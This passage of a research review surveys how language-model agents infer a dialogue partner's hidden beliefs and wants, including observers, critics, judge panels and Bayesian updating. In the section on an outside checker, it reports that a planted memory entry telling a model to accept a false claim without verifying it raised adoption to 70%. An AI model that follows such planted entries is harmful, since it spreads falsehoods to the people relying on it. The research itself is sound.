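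The student in these experiments also ends up with an average over what the teacher might have seen. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes how this affects training. At first the student mostly picks up useful behaviour and its scores rise quickly, but later it starts to learn links between the question and the hidden answer, which it can't rely on when the answer is absent. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review limited to mathematical reasoning, likewise warn that a teacher with too much information teaches shortcuts. The harm may be smaller in dialogue, because an observer's knowledge enters the training data only through the agent's revised lines, whereas in self-distillation the teacher scores every token the student writes.

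Robert and Qader recommend giving the teacher blank or random information to see whether the benefit disappears, a control that would suit dialogue pipelines. The equivalent for an observer would be to give it the assigned state of a different partner in a similar scenario. If the dialogues were just as coherent, the true state would have contributed little to their coherence.

Zhou and colleagues showed how badly a model can learn from dialogues written with full knowledge of both sides, but they suggest that agents could get limited access to their partner's true state to make up for lacking the human skill of inferring it. They also ask researchers to report how much each agent could see on a "simulation card" published with the data. For a pipeline with an informed observer, the card would need to cover the observer's feedback as well as the agents' prompts.

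### Rejecting, relabelling or coaching

An informed observer can check dialogues without talking to the agent, as the critic agent in LifeSide does while the dialogues are being generated. The benchmark follows 2,000 invented people over two to three years of their lives, with about 57 conversations each. For each of the user's turns, one model writes a hidden thought and then turns it into what the user says, which may hide or soften the thought. Another model replies using only the visible conversation, visible circumstances and memories open to both sides.

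The critic then reads the hidden thought, the user's words and the reply. It is prompted to check whether the exchange fits the intended state, including the user's profile, past events and present circumstances, and whether it keeps hidden and visible information apart. It is also prompted to label the turn with details such as the main emotion, its cause, the support the user needs and how much the user has disclosed. Only turns that pass stay in the benchmark. The critic also writes a note on consistency, but Wu, Deng and colleagues describe no step that sends the note to the model that writes the replies.

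Suppose a user who is terrified of failing a second exam says, "I'm fine, just busy this week," and the companion wishes them luck with their busy week. A coach like ToMMA's observer would tell the companion about the exam, and the companion would then seem very perceptive. LifeSide's critic can leave the exchange unchanged and label it as fear that the user kept hidden. The companion's failure to notice then stays in the data as a realistic example of what someone could have understood from those words.

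LifeSide's critic also checks the partner's lines. In the Bali dialogue, such a critic could have rejected or relabelled the remark about a budget, so that the persuader received no hidden information.

Rejecting dialogues can still put hidden information into the data, even though the speaker never receives any. In the example with eight equally likely states, a recruiter guessing at random is right one time in eight. If a critic keeps only the dialogues with a correct guess, every recruiter in the dataset will seem to have read its partner perfectly, and a student trained on them will learn the same false confidence as from coached dialogues. The size of this effect depends on how strict the check is. LifeSide's critic checks for consistency, and the companion is prompted not to resolve the user's distress at this stage, so a reply can presumably pass without showing any insight into the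 hidden thought. The paper does not report how many turns the critic rejected.

Relabelling avoids this selection effect because it keeps the failures. But it does not improve the dialogues, so it is of little use to someone who wants examples of good persuasion or counselling.

### How much detail a correction needs

If an observer does coach the agent, having the observer say less could reduce the leak. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a vaguer correction still works, but on a different task, the revision of faulty answers to difficult questions about programming, mathematics and logic.

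They took answers to 500 questions from OpenAI's o3 model and had Gemini-3-Flash write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in total. The versions swapped a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. Because Gemini-3-Flash had planted the error, it knew what was wrong, much as an informed observer does. It then wrote three short comments in the style of an impatient user. One gave the fix, one only named the problem, and one was little more than "wrong". Two models revised the answers with or without a comment, and a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged whether the planted error was gone. They tested the two vaguer kinds of comment on a smaller set of 400 answers.

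| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini-3-Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, being told only "wrong" produced about a third of the improvement that being given the fix did. That is a large share, since in the eight-state example "wrong" carries only about a sixteenth as many bits as the full answer. This is probably because a faulty program or proof contains evidence of its error, so a model that knows something is wrong can look for it. A transcript may contain no such evidence. The recruiter could reread "it's a big move" many times without learning about the friends, and "wrong" would only make it guess again.

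Bare criticism also did harm in one case, where telling Gemini-3-Flash "wrong" lowered the share of cause-and-effect errors it repaired from 84.8% to 79.6%. Confusing a belief with a desire may be a similar mistake, since the right elements are present but in the wrong places, so an observer might do better to name the problem there. The experiment did not test the effect of false alarms, because every answer contained an error.

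Don-Yehiya and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of the same model with and without privileged information. When they showed Gemini-3.1-Pro the correct fix, its judgments of whether an answer had been repaired agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa 0.81). They then withheld the fix and asked it to choose the better of two revisions, only one of which had removed the error. It chose the repaired answer 80.8% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when the stronger Gemini-3-Flash had. The errors left in Gemini-3-Flash's revisions were ones a capable model had failed to find by itself, and they were hard for the judge too.

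Another test suggests the same. Gemini-3-Flash judged pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions, and it picked the repaired one 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the planted error unaided, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. If this carries over to dialogue, a transcript-only observer built on the same model as the role-playing agent will tend to miss the misreadings that the agent could not catch by itself.

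## Whether an observer can find the error from the transcript alone

*Mind or Message?* is the closest test in dialogue of an observer that sees only the transcript. Li, Chen and colleagues had a model infer a negotiator's priorities from a finished transcript, addressing it sometimes as the other negotiator and sometimes as an uninvolved reader. It did about equally well in both roles and was wrong nearly half the time in each.

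### Negotiations with a known answer

In each of the 40 scenarios, the two sides negotiate five issues and can settle each at one of five levels. Two issues matter much more to one side than to the other, so both sides gain by trading concessions. They want opposite outcomes on one issue and the same outcome on another, and the remaining issue matters little to either. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, so a program can score them all and find the efficient ones, where neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

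Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times, swapping seats and following instructions that either required honesty about their priorities or allowed them to mislead. Li, Chen and colleagues then froze the 160 transcripts. For each negotiator's side, they put nine versions of the same questions to a reader model, for 2,880 probes in all. In each probe, the reader saw the list of issues, a private point table and the transcript. In eight of the nine versions, it had to report the other side's priorities, the lowest score that side would accept, and any issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

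The negotiating agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns, so an observer that read the transcripts for signs of friction would have found little to object to. But only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, and 76.6% missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures.

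### The negotiator and the outsider

The reader named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time when addressed as the negotiator and 53.8% of the time when addressed as an outsider, a difference that is not statistically significant. Guessing among five issues would give 20%. The outsider was also no better at spotting the shared interest, which it did 35.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the negotiator.

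Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that taking part in a negotiation gives an agent no advantage in reading its partner, but their design can't quite show this because a single model answered all the probes. The "negotiator" was that model given a transcript and a point table, without the original agent's reasoning during the negotiation. The study therefore compared two ways of prompting the same model. This is still the relevant comparison for a pipeline whose observer is a second copy of the role-playing agent, and here prompting the model as an outsider did not measurably improve its reading of the partner.

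A copy could still be useful if it misread different partners than the negotiator did, because their disagreements would show which inferences to check. The averages don't show how often the two roles failed on the same partner, but another probe suggests that the overlap is large. In that probe, the reader had to say what the partner believed about the negotiator's priorities. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents follow the conversation better than they understand the mind behind it. But the same reader model had also supplied the partner's belief, so it was partly predicting its own answers. Two calls to one model seem to interpret a transcript similarly, even where the interpretation is wrong.

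The 53.8% score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the transcripts contain enough information to identify the top priority. The score is close to the best possible if that is true of only 60% of them, but far below it if it is true of 95%. The scenarios are synthetic and regular, and the reader had the whole conversation, whereas an observer that intervenes midway would have only part of it.

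People understand a speaker better when they take part in the conversation. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), human overhearers and vision-language models tried to work out which objects a speaker was describing. Both did worse than the people the speaker was talking to, even though the overhearers had access to every word. A listener in the conversation can say that a description is unclear, which an overhearer can't do. An observer in a dialogue pipeline is also an overhearer, but it can tell the role-playing agent to ask for clarification.

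### The reader's own stake

The outside reader's answers depended partly on its own interests. It named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its point table matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when its table ran the opposite way. This 15-point projection effect comes from two of the nine versions. The gap was between 13.8 and 17.5 points in every combination of negotiating model and seat, but it has not been replicated with a second reader.

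Other changes mattered less. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive tone gave a score of 52.5%, compared with 47.2% for an accommodating tone. Describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference to this score, though the reader estimated that a senior partner would hold out for about one point more.

Most of the 15-point gap comes from the matching table, which raised the score 12.8 points above the ordinary outsider's. The opposite table lowered the score by only 2.2 points. The two sides always had different top priorities, so an ordinary outsider that projected its own preference was already wrong.

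Every reader in the study had a point table, but an observer doesn't need one. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest making an agent's own stake less prominent, or having the agent commit to a guess about its partner before it sees its own table. The simplest way to apply this to an observer is to leave the table out of its prompt. No one has tested whether a reader with no stake would do better than 53.8%.

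Strong models do not always project. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) used a story task on which people's own knowledge tends to distort their judgement of what a character believes. GPT-5 showed no such distortion and gave nearly all its probability to the answer that fitted the character's belief. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned less well. This result is compatible with the negotiation study. The story determines what the character believes, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues think their reader fell back on its own preferences where the transcript left the answer open. An observer may therefore be most biased when the transcript provides the least evidence.

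The reader's stated confidence barely differed between correct and incorrect readings. Across 2,560 probes, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.65, averaging 0.537 when the top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong. An observer that spoke up only when the agent was unsure would therefore do little better than one that spoke up at random.

Negotiations with more accurate readings also ended in only slightly better deals. Li, Chen and colleagues split 154 negotiations at the median accuracy. Deals in the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. They captured the shared interest 26.7% of the time, compared with 18.8%. The researchers measured accuracy after the talks, so these figures cannot show that better readings caused better deals. Cosentino and colleagues controlled what the agents knew. When only the seller learned the buyer's preferences,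 the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse.

### Tracking beliefs in a team

Negotiators may want to hide what they think. Teammates usually want to be understood, but a transcript can still mislead a reader about their beliefs. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025, presented at SIGDIAL 2026), Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied pairs of people searching a building. The searcher walked through the rooms while the director, using a partly wrong map, gave instructions over an audio link.

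The study covers six conversations with 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, an annotator recorded what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, and any new goal or commitment. Three language models and a pair of people did this from the transcript alone. Human annotators who could also watch the searcher's head-camera video produced the reference version. A judge model then compared each transcript-only record with the reference, field by field, and sorted the mismatches into four types:

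- **Belief contradiction:** the reference places the searcher at a cardboard box, and the record places them in room 1.
- **False belief:** the record has the director believing that room 3 contains a green box, when the reference has a pink one.
- **Unsupported belief:** the record adds something that the reference neither confirms nor rules out.
- **Omission:** the reference notes that the director now wants the searcher to go to corridor 2, and the record notes no change.

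Contradictions and false beliefs are hard to tell apart. The paper's main text defines a contradiction as opposing beliefs held by the searcher and the director, but the judge's instructions define it as a disagreement between two annotators. The counts presumably follow the second definition.

The table shows the total mismatches across the six conversations. The last column gives the share of the judge's findings that people confirmed, for the first conversation only.

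| Author of the record | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Judge | Findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | o3-mini | 88% |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | Gemma 8.5B | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |

The judges had the reference, as an informed observer would, but between 12% and 48% of the mismatches they reported were still wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on the human records than on its own records. These percentages don't account for mismatches the judges missed. Newer models may well do better, but access to the true state evidently doesn't guarantee a correct comparison.

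Each language model evaluated its own record, so differences between the models are hard to interpret. Gemma found a single omission, which could mean that its record was unusually complete or that it rarely detected what was missing.

Unsupported beliefs are the most promising target for an observer that sees only the transcript, because it can check whether any line in the conversation supports an inference. The recruiter's note about rent would fail that check, since nobody had mentioned rent. The models made this kind of error far more often than people did, although the judge's mistakes make the exact counts unreliable.

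Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report that spatial references and disfluencies, such as "uh" and drawn-out words, caused the models to make errors. In one example, the searcher only answers "yes", and Gemma adds a belief about whether the searcher knows where a platform and a cubicle are. In another, the director says, "and uh there's a cubicle on your right hand side", then asks about a door, and o3-mini infers that the director wants to confirm the surroundings to navigate accurately. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz attribute this inference to the "uh", but it seems a fair reading of someone checking a map, and the reference may have left it out. In a third example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly records no change after "okay so u:m". An observer might look for errors in places like these, but these few examples don't show how often hesitation causes one.

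Some misunderstandings don't show up in what people say. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, analysed 128 conversations in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. If one map shows two parked vans and the other shows only one, both people can say "the parked van" and keep talking while thinking of different vans. When a landmark appeared twice on one map and once on the other, the listener misunderstood 12.0% of the references to it, compared with 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both maps.

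Zhu and colleagues also found that language models did better when given the relevant participant's viewpoint than when given both participants' information. With both maps, a model can identify the van the speaker means but easily miss that the listener doesn't know which one it is. An observer might therefore do better if it were prompted to read the conversation as the partner would, with only the partner's information.

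### The case for a separate checker

A separate observer may help even if it is no more accurate than the agent, because an agent can be able to recognise an error and still not point it out in its own notes. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* with arithmetic and logic problems, not mental states.

Researchers inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning on a problem. They kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting the step, then told it to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they also repeated the false step verbatim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. A judge model counted a correction only if the tested model explicitly identified the step as wrong.

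Presenting the step as a memory entry raised explicit corrections from 0% to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, and from 17% to 70% for Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, the most effective outside source raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine of these ten results remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. In the other two, the models already caught most errors without help.

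With Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the step inside the model's own thoughts added only 7 points, so repetition does not explain the effect. When the prompt warned only in general terms that earlier thoughts might contain errors, the model explicitly corrected the step in just 3% of cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check the claim but has not learned to identify a piece of its own thinking and reject it.

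The extra corrections did not improve the final answers. In the arithmetic problems where Chen and colleagues checked this, the two models already reached the right answer 70% to 77% of the time by recalculating without saying so. None of the outside sources changed that significantly. Llama-3.3-70B gave fewer right answers with the memory entry that produced the most explicit corrections, 57% compared with 70%, though with so few problems this could be chance.

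Explicit correction may matter more in a dialogue, because the agent reuses its written inference on later turns. A recruiter that drops the housing allowance from one reply but keeps "worried about rent" in its notes could easily return to the subject. An observer might get the note removed by quoting it back to the agent as if someone else had claimed it. The observer may not need to be a different model, since in the experiment a model corrected its own error once the error seemed to come from elsewhere.

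But the researchers already knew which step was false and showed it to the model, whereas an observer has to find the error first. The model could also check the step by calculating, which the recruiter can't do with its guess about rent.

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B with false claims on arithmetic problems that it had solved correctly. The model adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it appeared among the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source. When that source was a memory entry, adding one sentence that told the model to treat the entry as true and not verify it raised the rate to 70%. The wording of an observer's feedback could therefore determine whether the agent checks a mistaken correction or accepts it.

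### The bias of an outside checker

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and personal faults for other people's. Psychologists call this *actor-observer asymmetry*. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in how language models assign blame for failed tasks.

GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failures whose cause was deliberately ambiguous. Half involved a person and an agent, and half involved an agent that planned a task and another that carried it out. In a coding example, the agent might have misread the request, or the request might have been too vague. Each model under test judged every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. It had to blame either the agent or the circumstances, and only its assigned role changed between the two judgements.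 The table shows how often the verdict changed with the role.

| Model | Person and agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 32% |

Some verdicts might have changed between two calls by chance, but chance would produce changes in both directions about equally, and most changes went in the same direction as in people. In the accounts with two agents, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict 26 times, and in 23 of those it blamed the circumstances when it was the actor and the agent when it was the reviewer. GPT-5.1's figure for accounts with a person and an agent is low partly because it blamed the agent from both perspectives in 94% of them.

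If the pattern carries over to dialogue, an observer will too readily conclude that the role-playing agent misread its partner when the partner was vague or had changed its mind. An agent reviewing itself will too readily call the partner unclear. Using an observer instead of self-review would then replace one bias with the opposite one.

Li, Wu and colleagues' remedy is a training method called ReTAS. The model first gives the explanation its role suggests, for example that an agent failed because it lacked the right documents. It then tests the opposite view against the evidence and settles on a cause and a course of action. Training requires cases where the cause is known, so the researchers used questions about financial reports and databases. They attributed a wrong answer to the answering model if the system had retrieved the necessary evidence, and to an outside cause if it had not.

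GPT-5.1 wrote two worked examples for each question, one starting from a defensive agent and one from a critical reviewer. The two examples had to reach the same verdict. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, identifying the cause and answering correctly.

On the financial questions, the untrained model identified the right cause 50.0% of the time when it took both roles. Putting the three steps in its prompt raised this to 57.6%, and training raised it to 71.2%. The share of cases where it blamed circumstances when it was the actor and itself when it was the reviewer fell from 22.7% to 5.4%. The trained model's verdict still depended on its role in 12.4% of the financial cases and 21.9% of the database cases.

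The researchers also tried the three steps in simulated sales talks between a Qwen3-4B seller and a stronger buyer. Total profit was $157 without reflection, $135 with an added reviewer and $168 with the three steps. The differences are small, but adding a reviewer does not guarantee a better result.

A version of ReTAS for dialogue would need misreadings whose cause is known. Pipelines that assign the partner a hidden state could supply them, because a checker with access to that state can determine whether the partner expressed the belief that the agent missed. The agent misread the partner if the belief was expressed. Otherwise the agent had too little information, and the right correction is to ask a question.

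### Pooling several observers

A pipeline could also use several observers and combine their judgements. Huang and Hadfi (2025) tried this in *Beyond Self-Reports*, but with personality ratings, which describe stable traits rather than what a partner believes at a given moment. They gave 100 agents hidden personality profiles and assigned each agent 15 observers, who played its friends, relatives and colleagues. Each observer talked with the agent in five scenarios and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire about it.

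The average rating came closer to the hidden profile as observers were added, but the improvement levelled off after five to seven. Its correlation with the profile settled at around 0.85 for four of the five traits. For openness it stayed near 0.6, probably because curiosity and imagination are less visible in conversation. A partner's unspoken worry may be similarly hard to rate.

Averaging observers' ratings removes errors that differ between observers, but not errors they all share. In this study, the observers rated the agents' agreeableness 0.91 points higher on a five-point scale than the agents rated their own. Adding observers would not close such a gap, whether the observers or the agents are wrong. Each observer also had its own conversations with the agent, so a larger group had more evidence, whereas several observers of one dialogue would all read the same text.

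Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth this many independent judges:

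*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

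Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 of 1,000 items, they were wrong about 9% of the time. If observers' errors about hidden states are correlated to a similar degree, seven observers would be equivalent to only about 2.1 independent ones, and they would still sometimes unanimously approve a misreading.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem in Kohli's test, but projection might be easier to vary between observers because the designer controls each observer's stake. Five observers of a job negotiation could each receive a point table that favours a different issue. Each would be biased towards its own issue, so a priority that all five named would be more likely to come from the partner's words. This would not help when those words are uninformative. If the partner has said only that it's a big move, nine observers have no more information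 about the friends than one does.

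## Checking an inference against what the partner does next

A partner's next line may show what they want when the transcript so far doesn't. An agent can test a guess about a partner's hidden state by using it to predict how they will react. If a recruiter guesses that a candidate is worried about rent, the candidate should welcome a housing allowance. If the candidate instead answers, "That's kind, but it isn't the money," the guess is probably wrong. This check doesn't require access to the hidden state, so an agent can also use it with a real person.

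### Updating a guess with Bayes' rule

Suppose an agent selling holidays gives a probability of 0.7 to "wants to save money" and 0.3 to "wants to relax". It offers a cheap flight with a change of planes at night, and the partner replies, "I'd pay more to fly direct." Someone who wants to save money would give a reply like this with a probability of 0.1, and someone who wants to relax with a probability of 0.6. Bayes' rule combines these numbers. For a candidate state *s* and an observed reply *u*:

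P(*s* | *u*) = P(*u* | *s*) P(*s*) / Σ P(*u* | *s′*) P(*s′*)

The sum runs over all the candidate states *s′*.

| Candidate state | Prior | Probability of the reply | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save money | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28 |
| Wants to relax | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 |

One reply has reversed the agent's view, but it should still keep saving money in mind as a possibility.

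The two reply probabilities affect the result only through their ratio. If they had been 0.01 and 0.06, "wants to relax" would still have risen to 0.72. But the total would have been 0.025 instead of 0.25, so neither candidate would have made the reply likely. A very low total suggests that the true state is missing from the list. The partner might be travelling with a baby, for example.

The hard part is getting the reply probabilities. A language model can in principle compute the probability of a given sentence, but most commercial interfaces don't provide it, as *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Its method keeps several hypotheses in plain language and has a model score how well each one explains the observed action.

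In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model proposes hypotheses and estimates how likely each action is under each of them, and a program then applies Bayes' rule. In one test, a diner could have eaten at an open Chinese restaurant but walked on towards a Japanese one, found it closed and came back. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. Among 20 hypotheses, GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 48.4% with this method, compared with 1.2% when asked directly and 0.3% with Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews its reasoning in words. With Reflexion, it also became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food.

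Leaving the arithmetic to a program made no difference for GPT-4o but helped some weaker models. Most of GPT-4o's gain must therefore have come from considering each hypothesis separately.

The method also handles actions that should barely change a guess. In another test, Alice ate something other than her favourite food in three out of four scenes because she was ill or had little choice. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a 62% probability that she liked plain or comfort food. The method raised the probability of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, from 4.7% to 37.1%. Similarly, a partner who accepts the only date on offer reveals little about which date they wanted.

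### ToM-agent's predicted replies

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, applied the idea to open-ended conversation. One agent has a hidden belief, desire and intention, where an intention is a desire it has committed itself to acting on. The other agent tries to infer them as follows:

1. **Infer.** The agent lists three candidates for what its partner believes, wants and intends, with confidences that add up to 100%. It bases its own lines on the candidate with the highest confidence.
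2. **Predict.** It writes the reply it would expect from its partner if that candidate were correct.
3. **Compare.** When the real reply arrives, the system scores its similarity to the prediction from 0 to 1.
4. **Reflect.** The agent asks itself what would follow if its guess were wrong. It writes the reply it would then have expected, which the system also compares with the real one.
5. **Update.** The agent plans and carries out a revision, in which it can add a candidate, raise or lower a confidence, or delete a candidate whose confidence has fallen to zero.

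The prompts require separate confidence levels for beliefs, desires and intentions, so the agent can report high confidence about what its partner wants and low confidence about what they believe. In one published conversation, its confidence about the desire and the intention rose and stayed high, while its confidence about the belief ended low. But the prompts don't allow ties, so an agent would have to rank even the recruiter's four equally likely worries.

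ToM-agent starts from a prediction for the candidate it rates most likely instead of comparing all three, and a language model sets how much the confidences change, so the update does not follow Bayes' rule. The similarity score is also a rough substitute for a probability, because similar sentences can suggest opposite priorities, as in "I'd pay more to fly direct" and "I'd pay less and change planes".

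Yang and colleagues derived the hidden states from two sets of human conversations, one about emotional experiences and one about donating to charity. They ran 100 conversations of up to ten turns, and three annotators rated how close the agent's final guess was to the true state. They compared the agent with a simpler one that inferred a single state after each turn, without predictions or reflection. The table gives the F1 scores with GPT-4. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

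| Hidden state | Emotional, simple agent | Emotional, ToM-agent | Donation, simple agent | ToM-agent, donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Desire | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Intention | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The labels for recall and F1 seem to be swapped in the paper's table, so the figures here are the ones that fit the F1 formula. The paper also gives the threshold for counting a guess as similar as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is probably a misprint for 2.5. If 0.25 is correct, the test was very lenient and the scores are worse than they look.

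ToM-agent inferred beliefs and desires better than the simpler agent, but its guesses were still often wrong. The comparison doesn't show that the predictions helped, because ToM-agent also kept three candidates and reflected on them, while the simpler agent did neither.

A second experiment separates reflection from prediction by including an agent that reflects without predicting. It counts a conversation as a success if the partner declares itself understood within ten turns.

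| Agent | Emotional, GPT-3.5 | Emotional, GPT-4 | Donation, GPT-3.5 | Donation, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inference | 41% | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| Single guess | 39% | 45% | 39% | 49% |
| Reflection without prediction | 48% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| Reflection with prediction | 53% | 55% | 44% | 55% |

Adding prediction to reflection raised the success rate by 5, 4, 1 and 14 percentage points. If each success rate comes from about 100 conversations, differences of 7 points could easily arise by chance, so only the 14-point gain stands out. That gain looks large partly because, in that case, reflection alone did worse than no inference at all.

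The measure of success is also questionable because it depends on the partner's own judgement. When annotators assessed whether partners could tell they had been understood, F1 scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.54. Some conversations counted as successful probably ended with the partner wrongly thinking the agent had understood. The extra model calls were also expensive, at two to three dollars per conversation with GPT-4.

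### Predicting actions in a shared task

A prediction about an action is easier to check than one about a sentence. In *Overcooked-AI*, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup, a player predicted to fetch an onion either fetches one or does something else. In *ProAgent*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this game to test an agent that predicts its teammate's intention before choosing its own move. The cooks don't talk, so the agent has to infer that intention from what it sees.

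If the teammate does something unexpected, ProAgent can correct its memory by replacing the predicted intention with the actual behaviour, or by keeping the prediction and marking it as wrong. Both give the agent an accurate record, but keeping the prediction also lets the agent work out why it was wrong.

In a dialogue, replacing the wrong prediction with what the partner said would lose the most important part, which is why they said it. "Asked about direct flights" is accurate but doesn't explain the question. An observer would do better to annotate the prediction, as in "expected interest in the cheap flight, but the partner would rather pay for a direct one".

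ProAgent scored 204 in one kitchen, 184 without its beliefs about the teammate, and 100 when it also skipped its analysis of the scene. The beliefs therefore added 20 points in that kitchen, but the results don't show how much correcting them helped, because the researchers did not test an agent that kept its beliefs without correcting them.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Bayesian calculation. A person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side, so the robot has to infer the person's picture from the person's moves and remarks.

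The robot starts by giving each of four possible pictures a probability of 0.25. For each picture, a language model predicts what the person would do if that picture were their goal. A second call compares the predictions with what the person has done so far, and the robot uses the result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Unlike ToM-agent, the robot makes predictions for every picture, so it can tell whether a move that fits one goal fits the others just as well.

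Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Average steps | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. Four of the five students gave up on the third robot, so its 10.2 steps come mostly from unfinished tasks. The first two robots differed only in whether they used the inferred goal, which makes this a cleaner comparison than ProAgent's. The robot's average confidence in the correct picture also rose after each update, but a saving of 1.2 steps among five people is weak evidence.

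### Where the check breaks down

All these systems assume that a model can predict what someone will do next from that person's state. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with human conversations about counselling, emotional support and donations. Models received a description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, but not the conversation itself, and had to pick the real continuation from four options.

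Most of the 14 models picked the right continuation of the dialogue at a rate near or below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5 did so in at most 17% of cases, even though it identified mental states from the dialogue at least 93% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, picking the right continuation about 83% of the time. A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly, so the task is possible, and newer models may well do better than most of those tested.

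Guessing at random would give a score of about 25%, so scores far below that can't come from ignorance alone. Something about the wrong options must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those options, so they may have matched the described state more neatly than what the real person said next. An observer with the same weakness would overestimate how clearly people voice their hidden states, and would find errors where a partner was only being indirect.

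The models did better when they could also read the conversation, as an observer normally can. But then a correct prediction may come from the topic rather than the inferred state. If two people are discussing flights, a model can predict another remark about flights without knowing what either of them wants. To test the inference, an observer could predict the partner's reply with and without the inferred state. If the two predictions are the same, the reply can't show whether the inference was right.

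A model's predictions may also conflict with its own inferences. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o two stories with the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a distant basket, and in the other, between a film that starts soon and one that starts later. The model's predictions for the two stories correlated at only 0.48, and its inferences about desires at only 0.18. Its predictions of actions were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred from those actions. When such a model makes a wrong prediction, its inference about the partner may still be right.

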